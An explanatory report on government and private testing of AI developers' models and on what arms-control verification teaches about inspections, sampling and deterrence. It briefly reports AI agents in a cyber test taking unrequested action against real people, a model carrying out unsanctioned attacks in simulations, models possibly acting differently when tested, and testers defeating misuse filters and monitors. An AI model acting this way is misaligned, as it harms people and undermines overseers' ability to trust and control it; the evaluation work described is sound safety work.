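# Reciprocal evaluation visits and access arrangements between AI developers and governments: what they can verify

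## What are reciprocal access arrangements, and who takes part in them?

A reciprocal access arrangement lets an outside party test or examine an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's systems and gives the developer something in return. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has such arrangements with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025, testers from both bodies tested Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released them. Anthropic gave them early versions of its filters meant to block misuse, copies of its models with levels of protection ranging from full to none, and internal documents on how the protection worked. The testers reported several ways past the filters. Anthropic patched some of the gaps and, in one case, redesigned the system.

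This is Anthropic's own account, from *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both government bodies referred their readers to it, which is at least some evidence that the testers do not dispute it.

### Three forms of access

With evaluation access, the outside party tests a model, usually for a limited time and often remotely. Most of what governments do with AI companies today takes this form. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the developers had still not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.)

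Inspection means examining a site, a system or a record under a right that the inspected party has accepted or that the law imposes. An inspector might count the chips in a data centre or read the log of a training run. The right matters more than what is examined, because a party that has accepted inspection and later refuses it visibly breaks a commitment. A company that shows visitors around as a favour can stop at any time. So far, AI has very little inspection of this kind. Embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work within a developer for a sustained period with access close to an employee's, comes closest in depth, but it too usually happens at the company's invitation.

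In a joint deployment, the government uses the developer's model, or the two run a programme together. The main purpose is to get work done, and anything the partners learn about each other is a by-product. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a generative AI hub, in December 2025 and plans to add new models to it. In a smaller case, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that sorts conversations and catches attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic already runs the classifier on real traffic and reports, based on early data, that it works well.

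### Two meanings of "reciprocal"

A developer can give a government access to a model in exchange for test results, threat information, security advice or business. The nuclear classifier came out of such an exchange, because the agency knows what dangerous nuclear questions look like and the company has the model and the users.

Two states can also grant each other the same right. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency among European, North American and Central Asian states, each participant declares its forces and accepts evaluation visits from the others to check the declaration. A government tolerates foreign officers in its barracks because its own officers may visit the other states' barracks in return.

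Most current AI arrangements are of the first kind, and access runs mainly one way. Government testers examine the company's models, but the company does not examine the government's tests, some of which are classified, and the government largely decides what to report back. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US agreements in 2024, NIST announced that its institute planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and rules out any enforceable right against the government. It also rules out compulsory licensing, so developers can decline to take part, and an arrangement on these terms lasts only as long as both sides find it worthwhile.

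Allied governments have also made agreements with each other. In April 2024 the US and UK institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access. The models belonged to private companies, so testing them jointly is very different from one state inspecting another. For AI, matching inspection rights between states are still a proposal.

### The parties and what they want

Developers get expert labour they would struggle to hire. In July 2025 CAISI's testers found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with another attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it, according to its *Working with US CAISI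 and UK AISI* (2025). The company also hopes outside testing will build trust in its products and increase their adoption.

Developers also have political aims. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI and a single national regime in place of the separate laws that several states now have. A company that already works closely with the federal tester would presumably be comfortable under such a regime. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it makes cooperation with CAISI poor evidence that a company welcomes scrutiny in general. Cooperation also has drawbacks for companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, warns that those joining the new federal framework may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models,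 and that sensitive details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

CAISI is the developers' main point of contact in the US government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with a September 2026 order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". It signed its current agreements as CAISI. Its stated purpose has also changed. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described the task as protecting American companies from AI security risks. By May 2026, NIST put more emphasis on the government's own understanding of model capabilities and the state of international competition. The same tests can serve both purposes, but a company will care a good deal about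 which takes priority.

The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could soften the findings, while others think that closer ties might bring the centre more money and standing.

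The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has a different interest, because it may want to use the models it tests. Under the June 2026 order, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures how well they can carry out cyber operations. Agencies may then examine those models for up to 30 days before the developer passes them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service describes the purpose as probing models for both defensive and offensive uses, and a weakness that the NSA finds in someone else's software with a model's help is valuable to it while unpatched. Companies get security help in return. A presidential memorandum of the same month directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to help industry secure its data centres and models, which could include sharing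 information and providing technical support. Outsiders can't easily judge how these benefits balance in practice, because the government finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. The institute describes two aims in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*: to help governments understand the risks of AI, and to help developers secure their systems. It publishes much of what it finds, but it has no legal right to access any model, and nearly all the companies it most wants to test are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants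 US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode showed that a developer's home government can interrupt an access arrangement even when both parties to it are willing.

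The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. The EU's AI Act empowers it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, where those do not suffice, to evaluate the models itself. It uses these powers to check whether a company complies with the law, so it is closer to an inspector than the other bodies are, and developers have reason to be more guarded with it than with a tester who comes to help.

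Private evaluators work alongside the governments. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can finish on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception, such as a model hiding its actions from its operators. Anthropic lists METR beside UK AISI and CAISI among the organisations that have tested its models. Private evaluators want access and the freedom to report what they find, but they have little to bargain with beyond their skill and reputation. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit their access or do without them.

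### What the testers work with

A model is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, so companies guard them closely. A checkpoint is a version of the weights saved at one point in training. Testers given access before a release often get a checkpoint that the developer later changes. In November 2025, for instance, UK AISI published results on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

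Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are part of the model's training, which teaches it to refuse. Others are outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring that can get a user banned. Developers can switch many of these safeguards off for a tester.

Black-box access lets a tester see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access extends to the weights or to the model's internal activity while it runs. Much actual access falls between the two. OpenAI let UK AISI read the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor its products for misuse, and Anthropic showed government testers the scores that its filters assigned to their attempts. Both companies showed testers far more than a customer sees, but neither mentions handing over weights in its account.

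Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may fail a task because it can't do it, or because it refuses, lacks the right tools or runs out of time, so a tester who stops at the first failure will underestimate it. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI system may use in a test changes the capability measured. To avoid underestimating models, it has also run cyber tests with internet access on and the developer's cyber filters off. In one such test, AI agents took sustained, unrequested action against real people and organisations. The institute later pointed out that the public does not get models in that configuration. Results from such tests estimate a model's upper limit rather than predict what customers will encounter.

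### Measuring a model and checking a claim

Evaluating a model means measuring what it does, while verifying a claim means judging whether it is true. Suppose a developer states that its product will not help anyone make a biological weapon. A tester can evaluate the product by sending it a thousand dangerous requests and counting the refusals. To verify the claim, she also needs to know that customers get the version she tested, with the same filters switched on, and that her requests resemble what a determined attacker would send.

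Much evaluation can therefore happen with very little verification. Leading AI companies joined a voluntary safety pact with the US government in September 2026, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, the Associated Press reported.

A visit might check four kinds of claim, which call for different evidence. The most familiar kind concerns what a model can do. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish. Such a success is solid evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have failed to elicit the ability.

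A model's tendencies are separate from its capabilities, since it may be able to do something but hardly ever do it. In September 2026 the same institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Supporting a claim about tendencies takes many runs in realistic conditions, and even then the model may have behaved differently because it could tell it was being tested.

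Testing a model does little to verify claims about how the company manages it, such as whether the company guards the weights, follows its own safety rules, and notices when its systems misbehave. UK AISI has begun to attack AI companies' internal monitors to see what gets past them. This provides some relevant evidence, but much of the rest has to come from company records and staff.

The last claims concern what a company or state is doing without declaring it. A developer might have a stronger model it has shown to no one, and a government might have an unlisted data centre. Even skilled testers cannot show, by examining one model, that the developer has no others. The US framework depends on developers to volunteer their models, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline.

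## What does it take for a visit to verify a claim?

Suppose a developer promises a government that every training run will use less than an agreed amount of computing. It hands over a list of fifty runs. Inspectors visit, read the logs of ten and find nothing wrong. What the government can conclude depends on how precise the promise was, whether the list was complete, how the inspectors picked the ten, and whether the visit would have worried a developer with something to hide.

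### From a promise to a response

Verification is a series of linked steps. One party makes a commitment and declares what it has or does. The other observes, judges whether what it saw fits the commitment, and responds. A visit supplies only the observation. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) divides the process slightly differently, into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution, but it also treats on-site inspection as only one part of monitoring.

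A commitment can be too vague for any number of inspectors to verify. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but they did not agree on which warheads counted, so each side declared whatever number it chose. Neither could confirm the other's figure, even with information from inspections under START, an earlier treaty. The limit also did not apply until that final day, so neither side could violate it earlier. A developer's promise to train its models "responsibly" would be vague in much the same way, whereas an inspector can at least check a cap on the computing used in each training run.

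Many current AI arrangements allow plenty of observation but include few commitments, so there is often no specific promise that a test result could contradict. Such results may be useful as intelligence, which Woolf separates from their value for verification. During the Cold War, the superpowers argued about whether inspection or commitment should come first. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up any weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first and regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the Soviet ambassador Tsarapkin compared the test-ban talks of the late 1950s to arguing over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods.

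Someone has to judge what an observation means. Woolf calls this step essentially political, because treaty texts have gaps and the data leave room for doubt. In the 1980s General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe, wished he could show reporters photographs of acres of Warsaw Pact river-crossing equipment, which he took as a sign that the Pact intended to move west. SIPRI questioned how anyone could tell from a photograph which direction the equipment was meant for.

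The people who judge the evidence also have superiors, who may press them for a particular finding. During the arms talks of the early 1970s, Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, pressed intelligence analysts for numbers that would help him negotiate. There is a similar worry that political staff might soften CAISI's findings. In a working paper on the lessons of arms control verification, Ifft asks whether anyone can detect an activity and, immediately afterwards, who decides whether it is illegal.

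Once a government finds a violation, it can ask for an explanation, demand a correction, build up its own forces, leave the treaty or do nothing. In the 1970s and 1980s many American analysts expected violations to get no response, and some concluded that treaties with the Soviet Union were a bad idea however good the monitoring was.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors learned from experience that they could check a declaration carefully and still miss a weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Each state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they count and measure. This tests the declaration's correctness, or whether what the state declared is true. Completeness, or whether the state declared everything it should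 have, is a separate question.

For about twenty years the inspectors concentrated on correctness. They examined declared material at declared sites, one facility at a time, and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq, which had a full safeguards agreement with the agency, had a hidden nuclear weapons programme.

The agency already had the legal authority to look further, as its governing board confirmed soon afterwards, but hadn't used that authority. It then began to examine each state's nuclear activities as a whole. In 1997, the board approved a Model Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2022). States that accept the protocol give inspectors access to more places and information, which makes undeclared activity easier to find.

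North Korea was an early test of the new approach. In 1992 and 1993 the agency checked whether the country's declaration was correct and found inconsistencies that suggested it might also be incomplete. Satellite images from a member state pointed to two undeclared sites, and the agency asked to visit them and sample the waste there. The visit might have settled the matter, but North Korea did not grant access. In April 1993 the board concluded that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. This was weaker than a finding that North Korea had diverted material, but it was enough for the board to report the country to the UN Security Council.

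Even with the wider access, the IAEA offers credible assurance and says absolute assurance is impossible. Its strongest conclusion about a state, that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities, rests on having looked and found no indication of anything else. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told its board in 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly. An inspectorate needs information about where to look, from its own records, publications or other governments.

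In the example of the fifty training runs, the visit tests correctness. All fifty logs may be accurate while the developer carries out a fifty-first run in a data centre it rents abroad. Finding that run requires information from outside the visit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking AI chips along their supply chain to relying on the detection of secret data centres, and they expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help too.

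### Findings that come in time

A finding also has to arrive while someone can still act on it. The IAEA starts from the amount of material that could be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and estimates how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the processes. Inspectors need to come more often when the estimated time is shorter.

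AI has no settled table of this kind, but the same reasoning applies. If US agencies find a problem on day twenty of their 30-day look at a new model, the finding can still affect what the developer's other trusted partners receive. If a developer has published a model's weights, a warning a week later is much less useful, because nobody can recall the copies. When a fix is quick, as it was with ChatGPT Agent, a finding can do a lot of good even after the product is on sale.

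Clean findings can also become outdated. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, described an on-site inspection as essentially a snapshot of one time and place. Similarly, test results for a checkpoint become outdated once the developer trains the model further.

### The chance of catching a breach

Inspectors can rarely look at everything, so they take a sample. The numbers below are illustrative, and none comes from a real inspection of an AI developer.

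Let N be the number of declared training runs, d the number that break the limit, and n the number that inspectors pick at random. The chance that they pick at least one bad run is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n items out of N. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that happen to contain only good runs. With 50 runs, 2 of them in breach and 10 inspected, there is a quicker way to the same answer. The first bad run has a 40 in 50 chance of falling outside the sample, and the second then has a 39 in 49 chance. Multiplying the two gives 64%, so the inspectors pick at least one bad run 36% of the time.

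Inspectors may pick the log of a bad run and still not recognise it as bad, for example because the log is incomplete or someone has doctored it. The IAEA therefore separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of identifying it as bad, and detection requires both. Suppose the inspectors recognise a bad run only half the time. They have a 33% chance of drawing exactly one bad run, which they then catch half the time, and a 4% chance of drawing both, in which case they catch at least one three times out of four. Their overall chance of detection is 19%. Reading all fifty logs would raise it only to 75%, because they would still miss both bad runs a quarter of the time.

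The chance of detection also depends heavily on the number of breaches. If ten of the fifty runs broke the limit, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 92% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread cheating but often misses an occasional breach. A host can also make detection less likely by splitting its work into more runs. If the developer declared 500 runs, still with two in breach, a sample of ten would include at least one of those two only 4% of the time. An agreement that uses sampling therefore needs to define what counts as one run.

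The IAEA works the problem backwards. It decides what detection probability it wants and then calculates how many items to check, using an approximation of the formula above:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here β is the risk the agency will accept of missing a violation, and D is the smallest number of items a state would have to falsify to divert a significant amount of material. The agency commonly aims for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%. In the illustrative case, with two bad runs among fifty, inspectors would have to check 6, 15 or 35 runs respectively. Setting D requires deciding how much cheating matters. For nuclear material that amount is measured in kilograms, but for training runs somebody would have to decide how much excess computing is dangerous, and researchers disagree about how well computing tracks danger.

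These figures apply only to runs on the list. Inspectors have no chance of drawing a run the developer never declared, however many logs they read.

### When cheating pays

Even a 19% chance of detection might deter a developer that stands to lose a lot. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a host who may gain by breaking a rule. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) treat it as an extension of ordinary statistical testing. It is a game because the host can consider what the inspector will probably do before deciding whether to cheat. The same models apply to tax audits and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2014).

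In the simplest version, a host who cheats gains b if the violation goes undetected and loses c if the inspector detects it, which happens with probability p. A host who stays honest gets zero. Cheating yields (1 − p) × b − p × c on average, so it is better for the host than honesty when p is below b/(b + c).

If b = 1 and c = 4, again as illustrative values, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The check with a 36% chance of detection deters cheating, because a cheat would lose about 0.8 on average. The 19% check falls just short, since cheating then brings an average gain of about 0.05. The two checks differ only in how reliably inspectors recognise a bad log, so it may be worth spending as much on better records as on more visits. These calculations also assume that the host is indifferent to risk, but a cautious company might be deterred by the 19% check, and a reckless one might cheat despite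 the 36% check.

When the penalty for being caught is small, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises steeply. The table shows how many of the fifty runs inspectors would have to check if two runs were in breach and the gain from cheating were 1. All its figures are illustrative.

| Loss if caught | Detection must exceed | Runs to check if inspectors recognise every breach | Runs to check if they recognise half |
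|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 21 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 28 | no number is enough |

Purely voluntary AI arrangements are probably nearer the bottom of this table than the top. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise may suffer bad publicity and lose some government business, but it has no licence that a government could revoke. Governments could deter violations by raising the penalty instead of adding inspectors, provided that developers believe they would impose it. The last link in the chain affects the others because, if everyone expects a violation to go unpunished, c is close to zero and no realistic amount of inspection will deter it.

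Inspections can also reduce the gain from cheating, because hiding things is expensive and, as Woolf points out, a state that has to conceal a weapon may have less confidence that it works. If concealment halves the gain in the illustrative case, from 1 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 20% to 11%, and even the weaker check is enough to deter cheating.

But a calculating violator wouldn't list an illegal run. Visits can't detect an undeclared run, so the violator benefits from leaving it off the list unless something else might expose it, such as an employee, an unexplained chip shipment or another government's intelligence service. Visits to declared sites are still of some use because they push violators towards the more expensive route of undeclared runs, but they deter those runs only when combined with a separate way of finding them.

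*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour, which makes catching violators a secondary aim. Inspectors can encourage legal behaviour by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Without that commitment, an inspector who expects honesty is tempted to save money by skipping the inspection, and a host who knows this is tempted to cheat. A binding promise to check ten runs, chosen at random after the developer has submitted its list, removes both temptations.

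How much to reveal about the inspectors' abilities is less clear. SIPRI thought that some uncertainty about them helps to deter violations. But Paul Warnke, who led the American side in the second round of strategic arms talks, suspected that the Americans were better at monitoring than the Soviets realised, and that telling them a little more might have worried them more. Both could be right, depending on whether the host overestimates or underestimates the inspectors.

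### Advance notice

A host that knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. How much this matters depends on how long the evidence lasts and how quickly the host can remove it. Suppose that signs of a breach remain visible for thirty days and that inspectors come once a year on a random date. They have about an 8% chance of arriving in time. If they must give two weeks' notice and the host needs one week to clean up, the chance drops to zero. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

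Hosts can go beyond tidying up and actively deceive inspectors. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another facility to fill a gap while inspectors are present. The agency counters borrowing with simultaneous inspections, so that the same material cannot appear in two counts. It can also carry out some routine inspections without warning, and it takes swipe samples from surfaces, where traces can reveal work with nuclear material done long before the visit.

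Its most transferable method may be the one it developed for fuel fabrication plants. The operator sends operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. When the operator learns of an inspection, it has already declared its figures and can't adjust them to suit the visit. An AI developer could similarly register each training run as it begins. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep registries of what their chips do, and that a verifier re-run a sample of the declared work to check the registries.

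An inspector with a limited number of surprise visits has to keep their timing unpredictable throughout. Von Stengel's paper builds on a game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods. The host can cheat safely in the later periods if it sees the inspector use up all the inspections early, or in the early periods if the inspector saves them all for the end.

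Surprise is also hard to obtain, because the state or company being visited has to agree to the rules in advance and has military or commercial secrets to protect. The IAEA's unannounced visits to the sensitive areas of centrifuge plants, for example, are restricted to protect the enrichment technology. Most tests of AI models involve much less surprise, because the developer has to provide the model and so usually knows that the test is happening.

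### What a clean visit is worth

When a visit finds nothing, the host will naturally present this as good news. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the result should reassure the government. Suppose the government thinks before the visit that there is a 10% chance the developer is concealing something. Suppose also that honest hosts get a clean result 95% of the time and concealing hosts 70% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, though the 70% is roughly in line with the detection probabilities above.

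Out of a thousand such hosts, 100 would be concealing something, and 70 of them would pass. The other 900 would be honest, and 855 of them would pass. Concealers would account for 70 of the 925 clean results, so a clean result lowers the government's suspicion from 10% to 7.6%.

That is a small change for what might be an expensive visit, and it is small because concealing hosts pass almost as often as honest ones. A second clean visit would bring the figure down to 5.7%, and it would take eight in a row to get below 1%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each visit has an independent chance of finding the problem. If the developer hides its work somewhere the visits never reach, concealing hosts pass exactly as often as honest ones, and the government's suspicion should stay at 10% after any number of clean visits.

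The starting suspicion matters more than the visit does. A government that began at 50% would still be at 42% after the same clean result. According to SIPRI, the United States started from distrust and wanted compliance to build up confidence, while the Soviet Union held that states sign treaties intending to keep them, so that only evidence of a violation should reduce confidence. Two governments that far apart at the outset can look at the same clean inspection, reason correctly and still disagree. (What a host's decision to allow or refuse the visit says about its intentions is a further piece of evidence, with difficulties of its own.)

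Among the thousand hosts, 30 concealers and 45 honest hosts fail the visit. A failure therefore raises the probability that a host is concealing something from 10% to 40%, but the host is still more likely to be honest. An honest developer might fail because a run crashed and restarted and the log counted some of the work twice.

The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate of its statistical tests at a small value such as 1%. If the visits in the example had a 1% false alarm rate and still caught 30% of concealers, an alarm would mean a 77% chance of concealment. But lowering the false alarm rate usually lowers the detection rate too, because demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm means missing more real violations. SIPRI concluded that the need to keep false alarms tolerable limits how sensitive any monitoring can be.

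A mild first response to an alarm can ease this trade-off. If the first response is a request for an explanation or a second sample, a false alarm takes some time and causes some embarrassment, so inspectors can use a sensitive test. If it is a public accusation or a product ban, they will want to be much surer before raising an alarm, and they will miss more violations.

### How much verification is enough

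Inspectors can show that a host has violated an agreement, but they can't prove that it has complied completely, because however much evidence they collect, they may have missed something. Governments therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept, and the United States has used two different standards.

During the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. Officials in the Reagan administration thought this too lax. They thought the Soviet Union might break rules even where it gained no military advantage, and that letting it do so would be politically damaging. They asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations that called for a political response. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from that period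 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the new standard as stricter and said it emphasized on-site inspection.

In practice the two standards were quite similar, at least when officials were defending a treaty. Woolf cites Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator for Reagan, who applied a standard very close to the old test of adequacy when he testified in 1988 for a treaty banning a whole class of missiles. He claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the Americans seeing some sign of it.

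In theory, however, the difference in the number of inspections needed can be large. In the illustrative example of fifty training runs, assume that inspectors recognise every breach they see. If only widespread cheating matters, say ten runs over the limit, ten inspections are enough for a 90% chance of catching it. If a single breach matters, inspectors need to check 45 runs for the same chance. A government might therefore settle for detecting only widespread cheating, particularly when each inspection also exposes its own secrets to the other side.

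The looser standard works best where small violations do little harm. One extra missile makes hardly any difference to an arsenal of thousands. The standard may suit AI less well, because a single secret training run might produce the model that an agreement was meant to prevent. In that case, even "adequate" verification would mean finding nearly every breach. The looser standard would work better for an agreement on the total number of chips in each country, since a few missing chips would matter little. Arms control negotiators made a similar choice when they limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, instead of warheads, which could only be counted through the on-site inspection that Moscow refused.

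A demand for very strong verification can also be a way of avoiding an agreement. According to SIPRI, President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and his chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept. SIPRI reported similar suspicions about the Reagan administration, which called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable while many of its officials opposed any such ban. The concern about cheating may still be real. A practical test is to ask the objector how much inspection would be enough and see whether the answer changes once somebody offers it.

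Parties can also sign an agreement that nobody can verify. Donald Rumsfeld, the Bush administration's defence secretary, argued that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification because neither side had an interest in evading it. The treaty only recorded reductions that both sides had already announced. That can be a good reason, but only while neither side gains an interest in evasion. The Foreign Service Journal advised officials to admit when they can't verify an agreement effectively, and to go ahead anyway if it is still in the country's interest.

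## What have reciprocal visits between rival states shown?

Rival states have let each other's officers and scientists visit for decades, with very mixed results. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites and disagreed little about the measurements. A few years later, visits to biological sites in Russia, the United States and Britain settled almost nothing. Four cases show that the results depend heavily on what the visitors came to check.

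### The Vienna Document: barracks and exercises

Each December the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) are supposed to tell one another where their army and air units are, how many people serve in them and what major weapons they have. The claims to be verified are that these declarations are true and that no state is assembling a large force without telling the others.

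The OSCE has a separate kind of visit for each claim, and evaluation visits check the declarations. *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) requires a state to accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to 15 visits. No visiting state may use more than a fifth of the quota. A country that reports 250 units must therefore accept five visits a year, at most one of them from any particular rival.

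The visitors give five to seven days' notice and get one working day of up to 12 hours. The unit's commander briefs them. They can see its personnel and main weapons in their usual places, but the host may keep them away from sensitive points and equipment. Five visits would cover 2% of 250 units, so a single false entry could easily go undetected for years.

Inspections cover exercises and troop movements. A state has to accept up to three a year, on as little as 36 hours' notice, and the inspectors may spend 48 hours examining a specified area from the ground, the air or both. They are much better suited to finding an unannounced division in a forest, but only if the inspectors choose the right area to search.

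States carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year under the Vienna Document between 1992 and 2012, according to Wikipedia's article on the agreement. Verification continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. By October of that year, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification actions in Ukraine, and 11 states had carried out five in Russia. But visitors could not enter the areas they most needed to see, the parts of Ukraine that its government no longer controlled.

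In 2021, with Russian forces gathering near the border, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for asking about unusual military activity. Russia said it had no obligation to answer, but it accepted a Swiss inspection in Voronezh and Belgorod, two regions close to Ukraine. In January 2022, Latvia asked to inspect a joint Russian and Belarusian exercise to find out whether it was large enough to require notification. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and then stopped hosting visits before invading Ukraine in February.

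Western governments accused Russia of evading the rules for years by dividing big exercises into smaller ones, each below the 13,000-troop threshold at which a state must invite observers, as Rosa Hernández describes in *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (2023). Russia replied that many of these were surprise readiness tests, which would be less useful if announced. There was some support for this in the Vienna Document, which doesn't require advance notice of exercises that come as a surprise to the troops taking part. A visit could establish how many soldiers were in one place, but the dispute was over whether activities in several places were parts of a single exercise.

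Russia's complaints were about reciprocity. Its delegation accused 29 states of sending notifications late, and Bulgaria, France and Poland of failing to invite Russians to their bases. It said Russia was withholding its data because the Czech Republic had suspended its obligations towards Russia, and because anything Russia sent to the OSCE would reach the Czechs and Ukrainians. *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) also quotes the then defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, as saying that without trust, verification "becomes a source of intelligence information". This reasoning has some merit, but the timing of the refusals makes it hard to accept as the whole explanation.

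Most of the other states carried on. By February 2023, fifty had submitted their data for the year, and four more did so late. As a participant, Russia could still get this information without providing its own. That May, it also gave notice to end a separate agreement with Finland that allowed each country one extra evaluation visit a year, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Russia terminates bilateral agreement between Finland and Russia on military evaluation visits*.

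Proposals to repair the Vienna Document mostly concern better observation. In *The Future of the Vienna Document*, Shakirov (2019) suggested rules for the GPS equipment that visiting teams carry and talks on using drones to watch exercises. In 2026 the OSCE's secretary general called for a shared, continuously updated picture of military activity to replace the yearly exchange of old data (Vindobona, *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control*, 2026). Either change might have given earlier or clearer warning in 2022, but neither would have secured entry for the Latvian inspectors.

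### The Joint Verification Experiment: two nuclear explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both countries said they were complying. Through most of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based on seismic waves recorded outside the country.

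Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield by measuring the size of its waves at many stations and converting that size into kilotons with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield. The American formula came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler, so an identical bomb there produces stronger waves and the formula overestimates its yield. A 1965 American test in Alaska had already shown how large the error could be, because the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons when it was actually 80.

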